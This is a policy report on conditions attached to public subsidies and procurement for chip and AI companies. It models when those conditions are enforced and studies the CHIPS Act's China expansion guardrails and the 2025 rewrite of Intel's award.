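# Attaching oversight conditions to public AI subsidies and procurement

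## How conditions on public money work

Governments support companies with grants, tax credits, loans, purchases, and access to supercomputers or public land. An oversight condition is a duty attached to such support that lets an outside party check or limit what the recipient does. It may require a company to admit auditors, to report on the uses of its AI system, or to keep its newest factories out of a rival country. Governments have long put conditions on farm payments, research funding and bank rescues. More recently, they have put them on support for makers of advanced chips and AI systems, most visibly in the United States.

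The scale of public spending gives governments considerable potential influence. Public bodies worldwide buy about $13 trillion of goods and services a year, according to the IMF's *Policy with a Purpose* (2024), and purchasing accounts for 20 to 40 percent of national public spending in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In US military AI, contracts already set some of the rules that one might expect legislation to set. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls this "regulation by contract" and objects that such agreements bind only their signatories.

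A condition on public money requires a firm to do something extra that it would normally count as a cost, such as training workers or cleaning up its production. *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) excludes whatever the support pays for directly, so raising exports does not count as a condition of an export subsidy. Oversight is almost always an extra cost to the firm, so recipients have a standing reason to want less of it.

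### Forms of support

An agency that awards a grant writes its conditions into an agreement with the company. It can tailor the terms to each recipient and withhold money until the company has done what it promised. Tax credits are much less flexible because any company that meets the legal definition can claim one on its tax return, usually without negotiating with anyone. The conditions therefore have to be in tax law and apply to all claimants alike. The officials who check compliance are also more likely to be experts in accounting than in chip plants or AI models.

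Conditions on a loan are written as covenants, promises that typically last until the borrower repays. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can often demand the whole balance at once, but the condition may stop applying if the company repays early. When the government provides access to a resource instead of money, it can set conditions in the terms of use. The operator of a public supercomputer, for example, can require safety testing and cut off a user who skips it. A land lease can include similar conditions, though evicting a company from a finished data centre is a much bigger step than closing a user account.

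Conditions in a purchase contract are written as clauses, and a US agency's freedom to add them depends on how it buys. Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, compares the routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). The most common route for AI is Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts. Part 12 covers products already sold commercially and limits an agency's ability to demand terms that aren't customary in that market, so the seller's standard terms are the starting point. Many agencies get AI as an upgrade to software they already license, and adding an AI term would mean renegotiating the whole licence. Agencies that order through pre-agreed contracts run by the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, get whatever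 terms GSA obtained.

Two other routes let agencies tailor terms more. Part 15 of the FAR gives them the most freedom to negotiate, but it is slow, and they often avoid it for AI. "Other transactions" are agreements outside the FAR, used for research, prototypes and some production, and the two sides negotiate the terms. The Defense Department used them in 2025 for awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Tillipman complains that the commercial routes agencies favour for speed also make it hard for them to obtain audit rights and transparency.

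Conditions also differ in how they are drafted. In *Regulating via Conditionality*, Bulfone, Ergen and Maggor (2025) call a condition hard-coded if it fixes a behaviour that an outsider can check directly, such as an export quota. A soft-coded condition changes how a firm is governed, or what it discloses, without fixing a particular result. Israel's hard-coded rules required state-assisted technology firms to produce locally and barred them from transferring their intellectual property abroad. Unauthorised transfer of state-funded intellectual property was a crime. Canada's pandemic loans to large employers were closer to soft-coded, requiring recipients to keep disclosing their current and projected greenhouse gas emissions.

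Oversight of AI models will probably lean towards soft-coded conditions, since it is difficult to specify in advance exactly what a safe model does. Bulfone and colleagues regard such conditions as harder to enforce, although the conditions may steer a firm's conduct in situations that the drafters never foresaw.

### Which instruments are hardest to undo

A later government can drop some conditions with a signature but needs an Act of Congress to drop others. The table ranks the main US instruments from hardest to easiest to undo. It also shows who can grant a waiver, an official decision that a condition need not be met in a given case.

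| Instrument | What removes the condition | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A new Act of Congress | Only an official whom the statute empowers, on the grounds it gives |
| Regulation | A new rulemaking, normally with public notice and comment | The agency, where the rules allow exceptions |
| Executive order or agency memo | A new order from the president, or a new memo from the issuing office | The president or issuing office, or officials to whom the text gives that power |
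| Class deviation | A notice from the agency rescinding it | The agency head or an authorised official |
| Negotiated term | An amendment that both parties sign | The official responsible for the agreement, sometimes simply by not enforcing |

The ranking describes how long a condition is likely to last, not how strictly it restrains a company. A statute that lets a cabinet secretary waive a duty "in the national interest" may restrain a company less than a contract clause whose holder enforces it.

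A class deviation lets an agency depart from its purchasing regulations for a whole class of contracts. Under the *Class deviations* provision of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the head of a civilian agency or a designee can generally authorise one without a formal rulemaking. An agency that wants to make the change permanent should propose a revision of the FAR. For a single contract, the agency head may authorise an individual deviation if the contracting officer documents the reasons, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

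An overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) that began in 2025 added a check on class deviations. According to a Department of Homeland Security notice, the FAR Council, which is in charge of the regulation, must now approve them unless they carry out an executive or statutory direction specific to the agency. A deviation can last indefinitely. One Defense Department deviation, for example, stays in effect until the department rescinds it or it becomes part of the regulations. But rescission takes little effort. In a single memo in December 2025, the Department of Commerce withdrew fourteen earlier procurement memos and replaced them with one class deviation.

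The overhaul also shows how much can be changed through class deviations. The FAR Council first used model class deviations to replace every part of the regulation on an interim basis, and only then began turning them into rules through public comment, according to the law firm Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*. ASA's *FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that the first package of proposed rules, covering 17 parts, came out in June 2026, when agencies had already been buying under the interim text for months.

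A negotiated term, unlike a deviation, can be changed only if both sides agree. That requirement does little to stop an oversight condition from being loosened, because the company it restrains has little reason to refuse. Amendments can also happen very quickly. OpenAI and the Pentagon changed key terms of an agreement within days of reaching it in early 2026, and Tillipman attributes the change to a public backlash rather than to any formal review. That amendment added protections, but the procedure does not favour tightening terms over loosening them.

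### Remedies for a breach

For federal grants, the eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance* gives a rough order of escalation. The agency can begin by adding specific conditions to the award. If those cannot cure the problem, it may:

- withhold payments until the recipient takes corrective action
- disallow all or part of the cost of the activity in question
- suspend or terminate the award, in whole or in part
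- start proceedings for suspension or debarment, which can shut the recipient out of other federal business
- refuse new or continued funding for the project
- pursue any other remedy the law allows.

Some awards add an explicit clawback, a right to recover money already paid. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, lets the government recover funds from chipmakers that break its limits on expansion in China. In purchasing, the government can usually also end a contract without proving a breach, a right called termination for convenience.

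False statements create a separate liability. Under an Environmental Protection Agency rule reproduced by J. J. Keller Compliance Network, a recipient that breaks certain grant requirements may face action under the criminal law on false statements or the Program Fraud Civil Remedies Act of 1986. The False Claims Act is more powerful. It makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money liable for up to three times the government's loss plus penalties, so a company that knowingly certifies compliance it has not achieved can owe more than it received. The Act also lets private whistleblowers bring the case and keep a share of the money recovered.

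### When compliance pays

A simple model helps to show when these remedies deter anyone. Suppose a company has taken the money and is deciding whether to keep its promise. Let p be the chance that someone detects a breach, q the chance that the government then enforces, R the sum it can recover, and c the cost of compliance. A company that looks only at expected cost complies when

p × q × R ≥ c.

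If a company receives a $1 billion award (R), compliance might cost $100 million (c) and the government might have a 50% chance of detecting a breach (p). If the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the government will act on a breach it has found (q), the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.1 × $1 billion = $50 million. Compliance costs twice as much, so the company would expect to save money by breaching. To change that, the government needs q ≥ c / (p × R) = 0.2, or at least a 20% chance of enforcement once it finds a breach.

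Because the terms multiply, more inspection cannot make up for an unwillingness to act. At q = 0.1, even certain detection only makes the company indifferent, and at q = 0 inspection has no effect. Raising R helps more than adding inspections. If false-claims liability tripled the recoverable sum to $3 billion, a q of about 0.07 would be enough.

The model leaves out fear of prosecution, damage to reputation and the hope of future contracts, which all favour compliance, as well as slow courts and the possibility of bankruptcy, which favour breach. It also assumes that the company has already accepted the support. neiscenter's *Industrial Policy Conditionality* points out that conditions affect whether firms participate at all. Suppose the award is worth $80 million to each of two companies after project costs. A company that intends to comply will not apply, because compliance costs $100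 million. A company that intends to breach will apply, because it expects the breach to cost it only $50 million. A strict condition with weak enforcement can therefore select for companies that intend to breach it.

### What sets the chance of enforcement

Staffing affects both p and q. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, an article on the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns in its abstract of a widening gap between officials' authority to waive requirements and their capacity for oversight, as retirements, buyouts and job cuts shrink the acquisition workforce.

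The larger influence on q is probably how much the government would lose by enforcing the condition. Suppose that recovering the $1 billion would close a chip factory that the government values at $3 billion for its jobs and output. An official who enforces the condition would recover $1 billion but lose the government $3 billion. Enforcement is then worthwhile only if the warning to other recipients is worth at least another $2 billion, and much of that benefit would arrive later, perhaps under the official's successor. The company's managers can make the same calculation and will expect leniency. By this reasoning, q should be lowest for very large projects and for suppliers without a substitute, which may well be the recipients whose conduct matters most.

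This kind of dependence also occurs outside factories. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that military commanders relied so heavily on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that the administration would use government powers to keep it if the company tried to withdraw it. In the same dispute, the president nevertheless ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A government may still act against a supplier it depends on if the dispute matters enough to it.

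South Korea's industrial policy suggests one way to make conditions easier to enforce. Companies that missed export targets or failed to source locally lost preferential credit, and Bulfone and colleagues report that the state sometimes had their assets transferred to competitors. Presumably this let the state punish the owner without losing the plant. Korean exporters also needed state help to compete abroad, which gave officials leverage. Indian industrialists, by contrast, were protected from foreign competition and campaigned against the state's attempts to build institutions that could discipline firms.

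Officials must also be close enough to firms to know what is going on ("embeddedness") and independent enough to discipline them ("autonomy"), a difficulty Mazzucato and Rodrik take from the sociologist Peter Evans. In the model's terms, closeness raises p and independence protects q. The usual worry is that closeness erodes independence until the firms capture their overseers. Mazzucato and Rodrik reply that a state is more exposed to capture when it hands out money without conditions, and that conditions keep some healthy tension in the relationship. Their argument seems right about unconditional subsidies, but it depends on someone enforcing the conditions.

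### Staged payment and clawback

Governments can improve their position by paying in stages, with each payment due when the project reaches a milestone. For example, the $1 billion award could be split into five payments of $200 million, with the $100 million compliance cost split into $20 million per stage and a breach putting every outstanding payment at risk. Before the first payment, the whole $1 billion is at stake, so with p = 0.5 the company complies as long as q is at least 0.04. The threshold rises to about 0.07 before the third payment and to 0.2, the same as under the clawback, before the last.

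So by the final stage the arithmetic gives no advantage. Staging mainly changes q. An official can withhold a payment simply by not releasing it, and the company must then make its case for the money. To claw money back, the government has to demand a sum that the company has already spent on buildings and machines, and it may have to litigate for years. If q is 0.5 for withholding and 0.1 for recovery, the company would risk an expected loss of $50 million at the last stage to save $20 million, so it complies.

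This leverage has limits. Once a factory is half built, the company can threaten to stop work. The government and the company can also agree to release the remaining money early, as the Commerce Department and Intel did when they rewrote Intel's award in 2025. After the last payment, the government can only claw back money or exclude the company from future support, even if the condition has years to run. It could hold back a final instalment until the condition expires, but the company would have to finance that part of the project in the meantime, which defeats some of the purpose of a subsidy.

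### Who defends a condition once it exists

The model treats q as fixed, but politics will change it over a decade, and the support itself changes the politics. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the way a policy, once in place, changes who has an interest in keeping, changing or ending it. The classic account is *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993). Policies create "spoils" that beneficiaries organise to protect, as American veterans did after the first increases in Civil War pensions. They also lead people to make commitments that are hard to reverse. US Social Security pays today's pensions from today's contributions, so a switch to private saving would have made one generation pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. That ruled out any major privatisation under Ronald Reagan. Britain's earnings-related scheme was less mature, and Margaret Thatcher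 could shift provision towards private pensions.

Feedback can also work against a policy. Pierson cites the political scientist David Vogel's account of how the US regulatory laws of the early 1970s, which covered many industries at once, led executives in different industries to see that they shared interests. The executives formed or revived groups such as the Business Roundtable to promote those interests.

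Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* asks why some reforms survive and others erode after enactment. The book follows six US cases, including farm subsidies, airline deregulation and the federal procurement reforms of the 1990s, which Kelman (2008) notes in *How to sustain reforms*. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik said that policies tend to last when they lead firms to make hard-to-reverse investments and when they divide their opponents. Policies are most at risk in their early years. Patashnik cited research by Berry, Burden and Howell which found that a programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of being altered or ended in each year of its first decade. Compounded over ten years, that is a 34 to 40 percent chance. These figures are for whole programmes, and a condition could disappear while its programme continues.

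Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), are more cautious about how much a policy can do to protect itself. They describe a commitment problem in which today's officeholders may change their minds and will eventually be replaced by others with different preferences. Reforms that spread small benefits across the public while taking something from an organised group are especially vulnerable, because public interest fades just as the group prepares its next attempt to undo them. An oversight condition is a fairly good example of such a reform.

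The theory supports two rival predictions about conditions on public money. The first is that recipients will defend the money and attack the condition. Each recipient would save the cost of compliance if the condition were removed, so they share an interest in removing it, and nobody on the other side has as much at stake. The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, is a parallel case. Patashnik observes that the law survived but that Congress repealed much of what was meant to impose discipline, including the requirement that individuals hold insurance and a tax on high-cost health plans.

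The rival prediction is that firms that have already paid to comply will defend the condition against competitors that have not. Suppose $80 million of the $100 million cost is an initial outlay and the rest is upkeep. Once a company has spent the $80 million, repeal would save it only $20 million and would let rivals enter the market without the outlay. If keeping them out is worth more than $20 million, the company should want the condition to stay. This requires that most of the cost falls early, that recipients compete for the same business, and that the condition binds all of them. A regulation can meet the last requirement, but a term negotiated with one company cannot. Auditors may also defend the condition, because requiring outside inspection creates an industry of inspectors. Patashnik and Zelizer note that reforms with diffuse benefits sometimes last because service providers profit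 from them.

The two predictions imply different outcomes. If recipients attack the condition, most of them should lobby against it, and it should weaken while the funding continues. If complying turns recipients into defenders of the condition, they should split, and the firms that complied early should oppose extensions and waivers for those that did not.

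## The CHIPS Act's restrictions on expansion in China

The CHIPS Act's guardrails restrict what subsidised chipmakers may do in or with countries such as China. They serve national security rather than AI safety, but they are probably the most detailed conditions on any AI-related subsidy. The programme offers $39 billion in grants, loans and other support for chip production in the United States, and Congress did not want recipients to also build up China's chip industry. The U.S. Department of Commerce described two core restrictions when it released the final rule in September 2023. One bars recipients from materially expanding their chipmaking capacity in "foreign countries of concern" for ten years. The other limits joint research and technology licensing with "foreign entities of concern".

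The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the subsidy programme, set out the full terms in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). The restrictions cover China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, though in practice they are about China. NIST expected them to affect fewer than ten firms.

### Limits on expansion

Each recipient signs an agreement that records the capacity of its existing plants in these countries. For ten years from the date of the award, neither the recipient nor its "affiliated group" (roughly, companies tied to it by at least 80 percent ownership) may engage in a significant transaction that materially expands capacity there. Adding a cleanroom, production line or other physical space to an existing plant counts as material expansion if it raises the plant's capacity by more than 5 percent. Small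 additions count together, and building a new plant of any size also counts.

The restrictions have two exceptions for older, "legacy" chips. An existing plant that makes them may grow by more than 5 percent, but it loses this exception if new space or lines raise its capacity by 10 percent or more. A company may expand a legacy plant past that point, or build a new one, only if the plant predominantly serves the local market. NIST requires 85 percent of the plant's output, by value, to end up in final products used in that country. A chip shipped to a phone factory in China does not count toward the 85 percent if the phone is sold in Europe.

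Logic chips, which do calculations, are legacy if they belong to the 28-nanometre generation or an older one. NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, is legacy if it has fewer than 128 layers. The definition excludes chips with advanced three-dimensional packaging, such as the stacked memory used with AI processors, and types that Commerce lists as critical to national security. A plant making cutting-edge AI hardware would therefore qualify for neither exception.

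### Limits on joint research and licensing

A CHIPS Act recipient may not knowingly do joint research with a foreign entity of concern, or license technology to or from one, if the work involves a technology that Commerce has listed as a national security concern. The restriction lasts for the term of the award. Any company based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea is a foreign entity of concern. So is a company based elsewhere if those countries' governments, companies or residents together hold at least 25 percent of its votes, board seats or equity. Projects that were under way before Commerce listed the technology may continue if the recipient's agreement with Commerce records them.

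These limits go further than US export controls. One commenter asked NIST to confine them to technology that export controls already cover, and NIST refused because the subsidy programme has wider aims than stopping harmful exports. A recipient can therefore lose its award over a deal that an export licence permits.

### Notice, review and recovery

A recipient must notify Commerce of any planned significant transaction that may involve material expansion in a country of concern, even if it believes an exception applies. The notice describes the parties, their ownership, the chips involved, and current and planned capacity. The chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify the notice. Commerce can also open a review on its own initiative, including in response to a tip from an outsider.

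Commerce then has 90 days to reach an initial decision, in consultation with the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. If the decision goes against the company, it has 14 days to ask for reconsideration, and Commerce has 60 days to answer. The process can take about five and a half months, not counting pauses while Commerce waits for information. A company that loses must drop the transaction and certify within 45 days that it has done so.

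If the company goes ahead anyway, or has already expanded, Commerce recovers the full amount of the award it has paid. It can waive some or all of the recovery if the company signs and complies with a mitigation agreement, an amendment meant to reduce the security risk. Commerce has no such option when a recipient breaks the research and licensing limits. Commenters asked for one, but NIST replied that the Act requires Commerce to recover everything.

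If a sister company of the recipient makes the forbidden deal, however, the recipient's agreement can let Commerce choose a lesser penalty than the mandatory one, such as a mitigation agreement. A corporate group that wanted to license sensitive technology would then have a reason to do so through a company other than the recipient.

### A plant with 100,000 wafers a month

Suppose a company has received a $1 billion award and owns a plant in China that starts 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) each month. The rule measures capacity annually, so the agreement would record 1.2 million wafer starts. The 5 percent threshold is 60,000 a year, or 5,000 a month, and the 10 percent threshold is twice that. The table shows how the rule would treat four plans.

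| Plan | If the plant makes advanced chips | If the plant makes legacy chips | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cleanroom adding 4,000 wafers a month | Allowed | Allowed | Probably not needed |
| New cleanroom adding 7,000 a month | Prohibited | Allowed | Required |
| New cleanroom adding 12,000 a month | Prohibited | Allowed only if the plant meets the 85 percent test | Required |
| A second plant of any size | Prohibited | Allowed only if the new plant meets the 85 percent test | Required |

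Separate expansions are added together. If the company adds 4,000 wafers a month in one year and 3,000 five years later, it has expanded by 7 percent. It is less clear whether faster machines in the existing cleanroom count. The definition covers only increases that come from added space or production lines, so new machines would not count unless they amounted to a new line. But NIST writes in its analysis that recipients may upgrade their plants "if overall production capacity is not increased". Given this uncertainty, a company planning to get an extra 10,000 wafers a month from better tools would be wise to check with the government first.

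A company that undertakes any prohibited expansion risks having to repay the whole $1 billion, plus interest from the date of Commerce's final decision. The formal penalty is the same for 7,000 extra wafers a month as for a second plant, so a company that has decided to break the limit has little reason to keep the breach small. Commerce can correct for this by offering easier terms in mitigation agreements for smaller breaches.

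### What companies asked for and what they got

NIST published a draft in March 2023 and received 27 comments, mostly from companies and trade associations. It changed several definitions in response.

| Term | March 2023 draft | September 2023 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| What can count as expansion | New space or equipment | New cleanroom, production line or other space |
| Measure of capacity | Wafers per month | Wafers per year |
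| "Significant" transaction | $100,000 in total over the term | Left to each agreement |
| Affiliates bound by the expansion limit | From 50 percent of voting interest | From about 80 percent ownership |
| Affiliates bound by the research and licensing limits | From 50 percent of voting interest | None automatically, but agreements can add terms |
| Patent licences | Restricted | Exempt |
| Records to keep | All significant transactions | Only those involving material expansion |

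Removing "equipment" from the definition of expansion was probably the industry's largest gain. Companies argued that they constantly replace tools to stay competitive, and that the draft would in effect stop them from upgrading their plants for ten years. NIST agreed to count space instead, partly because cleanrooms are easier to monitor for breaches than output, which rises and falls with demand.

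The narrower coverage of affiliates matters most for joint ventures. Suppose a recipient owns 60 percent of a Chinese chipmaker. The draft rule would have stopped that chipmaker from expanding, but the final rule generally allows it to expand. The final rule still covers transactions between the recipient and the venture, and the venture's actions may still sometimes be attributed to the recipient under general legal principles.

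Companies objected that the $100,000 limit was far too low for an industry with such expensive plants and machines. NIST dropped the figure and said that different limits might suit different recipients. The law firm Crowell's *Final Rule From Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding* notes that more of the guardrails were left to negotiation with each recipient. Negotiated terms are easier to change, since the final rule lets Commerce and the company amend their agreement by mutual consent. When commenters asked for case-by-case waivers to expand legacy plants, NIST pointed them to this power.

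NIST refused to change the percentages. Companies wanted limits above 5 percent for ordinary plants and of 15 or 25 percent for legacy ones. They also argued that "predominantly" means 50 percent, or 70 at most. NIST answered that Congress had used 85 percent to define a similar phrase in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. Chipmakers added that long chains of distributors make the final users of their products hard to identify, and NIST told them to build the tracking systems they would need.

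South Korea had a large stake in these choices because Samsung and SK hynix, its two big memory-chip makers, have major plants in China and also sought US subsidies. One of the 27 comments came from a foreign government, but NIST does not name that government or separate its requests from the industry's. The Korean companies benefited from the new definition of expansion and the exemption for patents, but they did not get the looser definition of legacy memory that commenters had also requested.

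The final rule was stricter than the draft in a few places. It made clear that producing blank wafers counts as chip manufacturing. It also closed a loophole that kept a company off the list of foreign entities of concern if several Chinese investors each held less than 25 percent of it.

The September definition of material expansion mentioned only "existing" plants, which suggested that companies could build new ones freely. The Federal Register's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), an amendment that took effect on 28 December, corrected this by stating that any new plant is a material expansion. Commerce made the change without another round of public comment because rules about grants and rules implementing the expansion limit are exempt from the usual procedure. A later administration could use the same exemptions to raise the 5 percent threshold just as quickly,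 but only Congress could repeal the ten-year ban itself.

The comments give some support to the prediction that recipients will accept the money and attack the condition. Commenters generally endorsed the Act's security aims, but most of the industry's specific requests were for looser terms. The comments are not evidence for or against the rival prediction, that firms will defend a condition once they have paid to comply with it, because the companies had not yet received awards in 2023.

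### Enforcement so far

No notice, mitigation agreement, clawback or waiver under the guardrails appears to have become public by early December 2026. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated in October 2025, describes no enforcement case. It rules out exemptions and special licences but says that Commerce will consider mitigation agreements where feasible. The guardrails remained in place when Intel's award was rewritten in 2025.

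The lack of public cases is weak evidence that companies are complying. The rule does not require Commerce to publish the notices it receives or its decisions, so the department could have settled a case privately. But a large breach would be hard to hide. NIST noted in 2023 that expanding a chip plant takes years and expensive machinery, and that the trade press follows such projects closely. NIST expected at most ten notices a year and put the cost of reviewing them at about $110,000.

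In the enforcement model, once detection is likely, the government's willingness to act matters most. NIST was optimistic about this too, arguing that a company facing a clawback would be very unlikely to abandon its American plants because it would already have sunk money into them and sold some of their output in advance. If that is right, officials have less to fear from enforcing the rule. But NIST conceded in the same analysis that a clawback might affect a company's willingness or ability to keep building.

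### Export licences for plants in China

The guardrails have had few opportunities to restrict companies, partly because separate export controls also govern what chipmakers can do in China. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China, but Samsung, SK hynix and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which all later received CHIPS awards, got exemptions for their Chinese plants.

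The main exemption was "validated end-user" status, which lets suppliers ship approved items to a named plant without a separate licence each time. About three weeks after the final guardrails rule came out, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs Commerce's export controls, announced updated authorisations for Samsung and SK hynix (*Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership*, 2023). While these exemptions lasted, the companies could obtain approved American tools fairly freely, and the guardrails could be the main US limit on how far subsidised companies expanded the exempted plants.

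Commerce then withdrew the exemptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People’s Republic of China* (2025) removed Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese subsidiaries from the list of validated end users, along with Intel's former plant in Dalian, which now belongs to SK hynix. The change took effect at the end of 2025, and the bureau expected it to add 1,000 licence applications a year. According to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Escape Worst-Case as China VEU Ends* (2025), US officials had offered South Korea a "site license" with annual review as a replacement.

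The US then issued annual licences. The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reports approvals for the two Korean companies, and IBS Electronics' *U.S. replaces open-ended China fab access with annual licenses* reports one for TSMC's plant in Nanjing. The companies can still get tools but now need a new approval each year.

Export policy now restricts expansion with American tools more tightly than the guardrails do. The guardrails let a plant add space for up to 5 percent more capacity and do not forbid better technology. The Commerce Department has said since August 2025 that it does not plan to license any equipment that would expand or upgrade Chinese plants.

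SK hynix is testing that policy, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. The company wants to install American tools in an empty cleanroom in Dalian. It says this would not add capacity because it built the cleanroom in 2023. The Commerce Department has neither approved the licence nor formally denied it.

A similar argument could arise under the guardrails. Installing tools in an empty room might count as adding a production line, and whether that was an expansion would then depend on the capacity recorded in SK hynix's agreement. The rule lets Commerce record the planned capacity of a plant that is still being equipped, or any lower figure it finds appropriate. With 100,000 wafers a month in use and 130,000 planned, filling the room would be a 30 percent expansion if the agreement recorded the capacity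 in use, but no expansion if it recorded the planned capacity.

The dispute also shows that a company can offer US investment in return for leniency. SK hynix's US subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to spend about $45 billion on two plants in New York, and the company says it needs more output from Dalian to help pay for them. Solidigm executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November 2026. NIST's argument about sunk costs does not apply here, because the company has not yet built the New York plants and can still cancel them. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington risks imposing heavy costs on the companies whose investment it needs. That describes the problem fairly, but treating it as grounds for leniency would give any company with a large enough US project a claim to an exception.

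Still, an export licence gives Commerce more leverage than a clawback would, because Commerce can hold up the tools by not signing the licence, much as it can withhold a staged payment.

Export licences control the supply of tools, so they would be less effective if the Korean companies switched to other suppliers. Both companies were testing Chinese chipmaking equipment in August 2026 as a hedge against tighter US controls, according to the Thai business news site bangkokbiznews (2026), which reports that this equipment is 20 to 30 percent cheaper than Western equipment. Expansion under the guardrails is measured in wafers, wherever the tools come from, so the guardrails would matter more after such a switch. They would still allow some improvements. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies are raising equipment spending at their Chinese flash-memory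 plants through 2027 to upgrade existing lines, and the final definition of expansion largely excludes such upgrades.

The patent exemption may also be valuable. *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026) describes reported patent deals between those two companies and YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory. Under the March 2023 draft, a recipient making such a deal might have had to repay its whole award. The final rule allows it to license the patents, provided that no restricted trade secrets or know-how come with them. The more immediate obstacle is now a draft Chinese rule that would require Chinese companies to get a licence before exporting the technology.

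## How Intel's CHIPS Act award was rewritten

In November 2024 Intel signed a contract with the Commerce Department that attached many conditions to its CHIPS Act award. Nine months later the two sides removed most of them but kept the limits on expansion in China, and the government received shares in the company. Both versions of the contract are public, apart from some redactions, so readers can compare them term by term.

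### The November 2024 agreement

Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) offered the company up to $7.865 billion: $3.94 billion for three factories in Arizona, $1.86 billion for Oregon, $1.5 billion for a new factory in Ohio, $500 million for New Mexico and $65 million for workforce programmes.

To get each payment, Intel had to reach a milestone, prove it with invoices and other evidence, and comply with its other duties. Milestones in the programme cover construction, equipment installation and minimum production levels, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. If Intel missed a milestone's due date, it lost that payment. If it missed the final deadline for a whole project, Commerce could start to reclaim money already paid, but no more than 20 percent if Intel was on course to finish within a year.

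Intel also had to share profits from its projects in Arizona, Ohio and New Mexico. Once a project's cumulative cash flow passed a threshold, Intel owed the government a percentage of the excess, up to 75 percent of what the government had paid. The public version of the contract omits the thresholds and percentages. GAO reports that Commerce wanted these clauses to discourage companies from understating their future profits to get larger awards, and that it did not expect to make money from them.

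The workforce duties included prevailing-wage rules for construction. Intel planned to spend $56 million of the $65 million on training, $5 million on childcare near its plants and $4 million on bringing more women and disadvantaged people into construction jobs (Intel, 2024). It could not use the award to pay dividends or buy back its own shares.

The terms required Intel to file regular reports and let Commerce, its inspector general and GAO inspect the sites and the books. Commerce could demand its money back if Intel or its foundry business, which runs the factories, came under new control before mid-2031. Intel could avoid repayment by meeting certain conditions, such as spending at least $5 billion a year on chip research in the United States.

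### The August 2025 amendment

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a securities filing, summarises what changed. The full text is in Intel's *Implementing Amendment to Direct Funding Agreement* (2025).

| Term | November 2024 | After August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | In stages, after milestones | Remaining $5.695 billion paid at once |
| Completion of a project | All required milestones met | $7.865 billion spent on eligible costs across all sites |
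| Profit sharing | Share of cash flow above thresholds | Removed |
| Workforce duties | Detailed plans and a $65 million fund | Only what the law requires, and Intel may spend the fund on factories |
| Reports and inspections | Regular reports, access to sites and books | General duties removed |
| Change of control | Possible repayment, with exceptions | Only limits on prohibited persons and foreign entities of concern |
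| Dividends, buybacks and foreign plants | No award money for any of them | Kept |
| Expansion in China | Restricted for ten years | Kept |
| Joint research and licensing with foreign entities of concern | Restricted | Kept, but possibly expired |

The new definition of completion did the most to free Intel from its duties. Intel certified that it had already spent $7.865 billion, so Commerce treated all six of Intel's projects as complete on the day of the amendment, whatever state the factories were in. According to GAO, Intel also no longer has to report progress on the milestones it had not yet reached.

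Intel can also move money between sites, as long as no project ends up with more than $3 billion. For example, it could move all $1.5 billion meant for Ohio to Arizona and Oregon.

Commerce gave up a good deal of leverage. Before the amendment, it could withhold 72 percent of the award by declining to approve a payment, but now it can only try to recover money it has already paid.

### Did the statutory terms survive?

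The rewritten award appears to have kept the terms Congress wrote into law and dropped those Commerce negotiated. The contract supports this reading: the two sides agreed to release Intel from its obligations "to the maximum extent permissible under Applicable Law", so they kept roughly what they believed they could not remove. Five kinds of breach still count as a default, all with some basis in the CHIPS legislation: breaking the China guardrails, misusing the money, missing a project's final deadline, coming under the control of a foreign entity of concern or a similar prohibited party, and abandoning the commitments to workers and communities that the law requires of applicants. The new terms dropped profit sharing and the $5 billion research condition, both of which were products of negotiation.

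But some of the surviving terms are much weaker than they look. Under the 2024 agreement, Commerce must follow a statutory procedure, including notice to Congress, to waive or change the final deadline. The amendment kept that date but redefined "completion", so Intel immediately met every deadline.

The same definition also affects the limits on foreign control and the commitments to workers and communities, which apply only until the projects are complete. If the projects were complete on the day of the amendment, those duties seem to have expired the same day the two sides agreed to keep them.

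The limits on joint research and licensing have the same problem. Under the contract they end when the projects are complete, yet Intel told investors that they continue to apply. Perhaps Intel and Commerce both regard them as binding regardless of the definition, but in a dispute, Intel could plausibly argue that they had lapsed.

The ban on expansion in China avoids this difficulty because it lasts ten years whether or not the factories are finished, so Intel remains bound until November 2034. A statutory term therefore seems safest when the statute also sets its duration. If the contract sets the duration or defines the key words, negotiators can make the term ineffective without deleting it.

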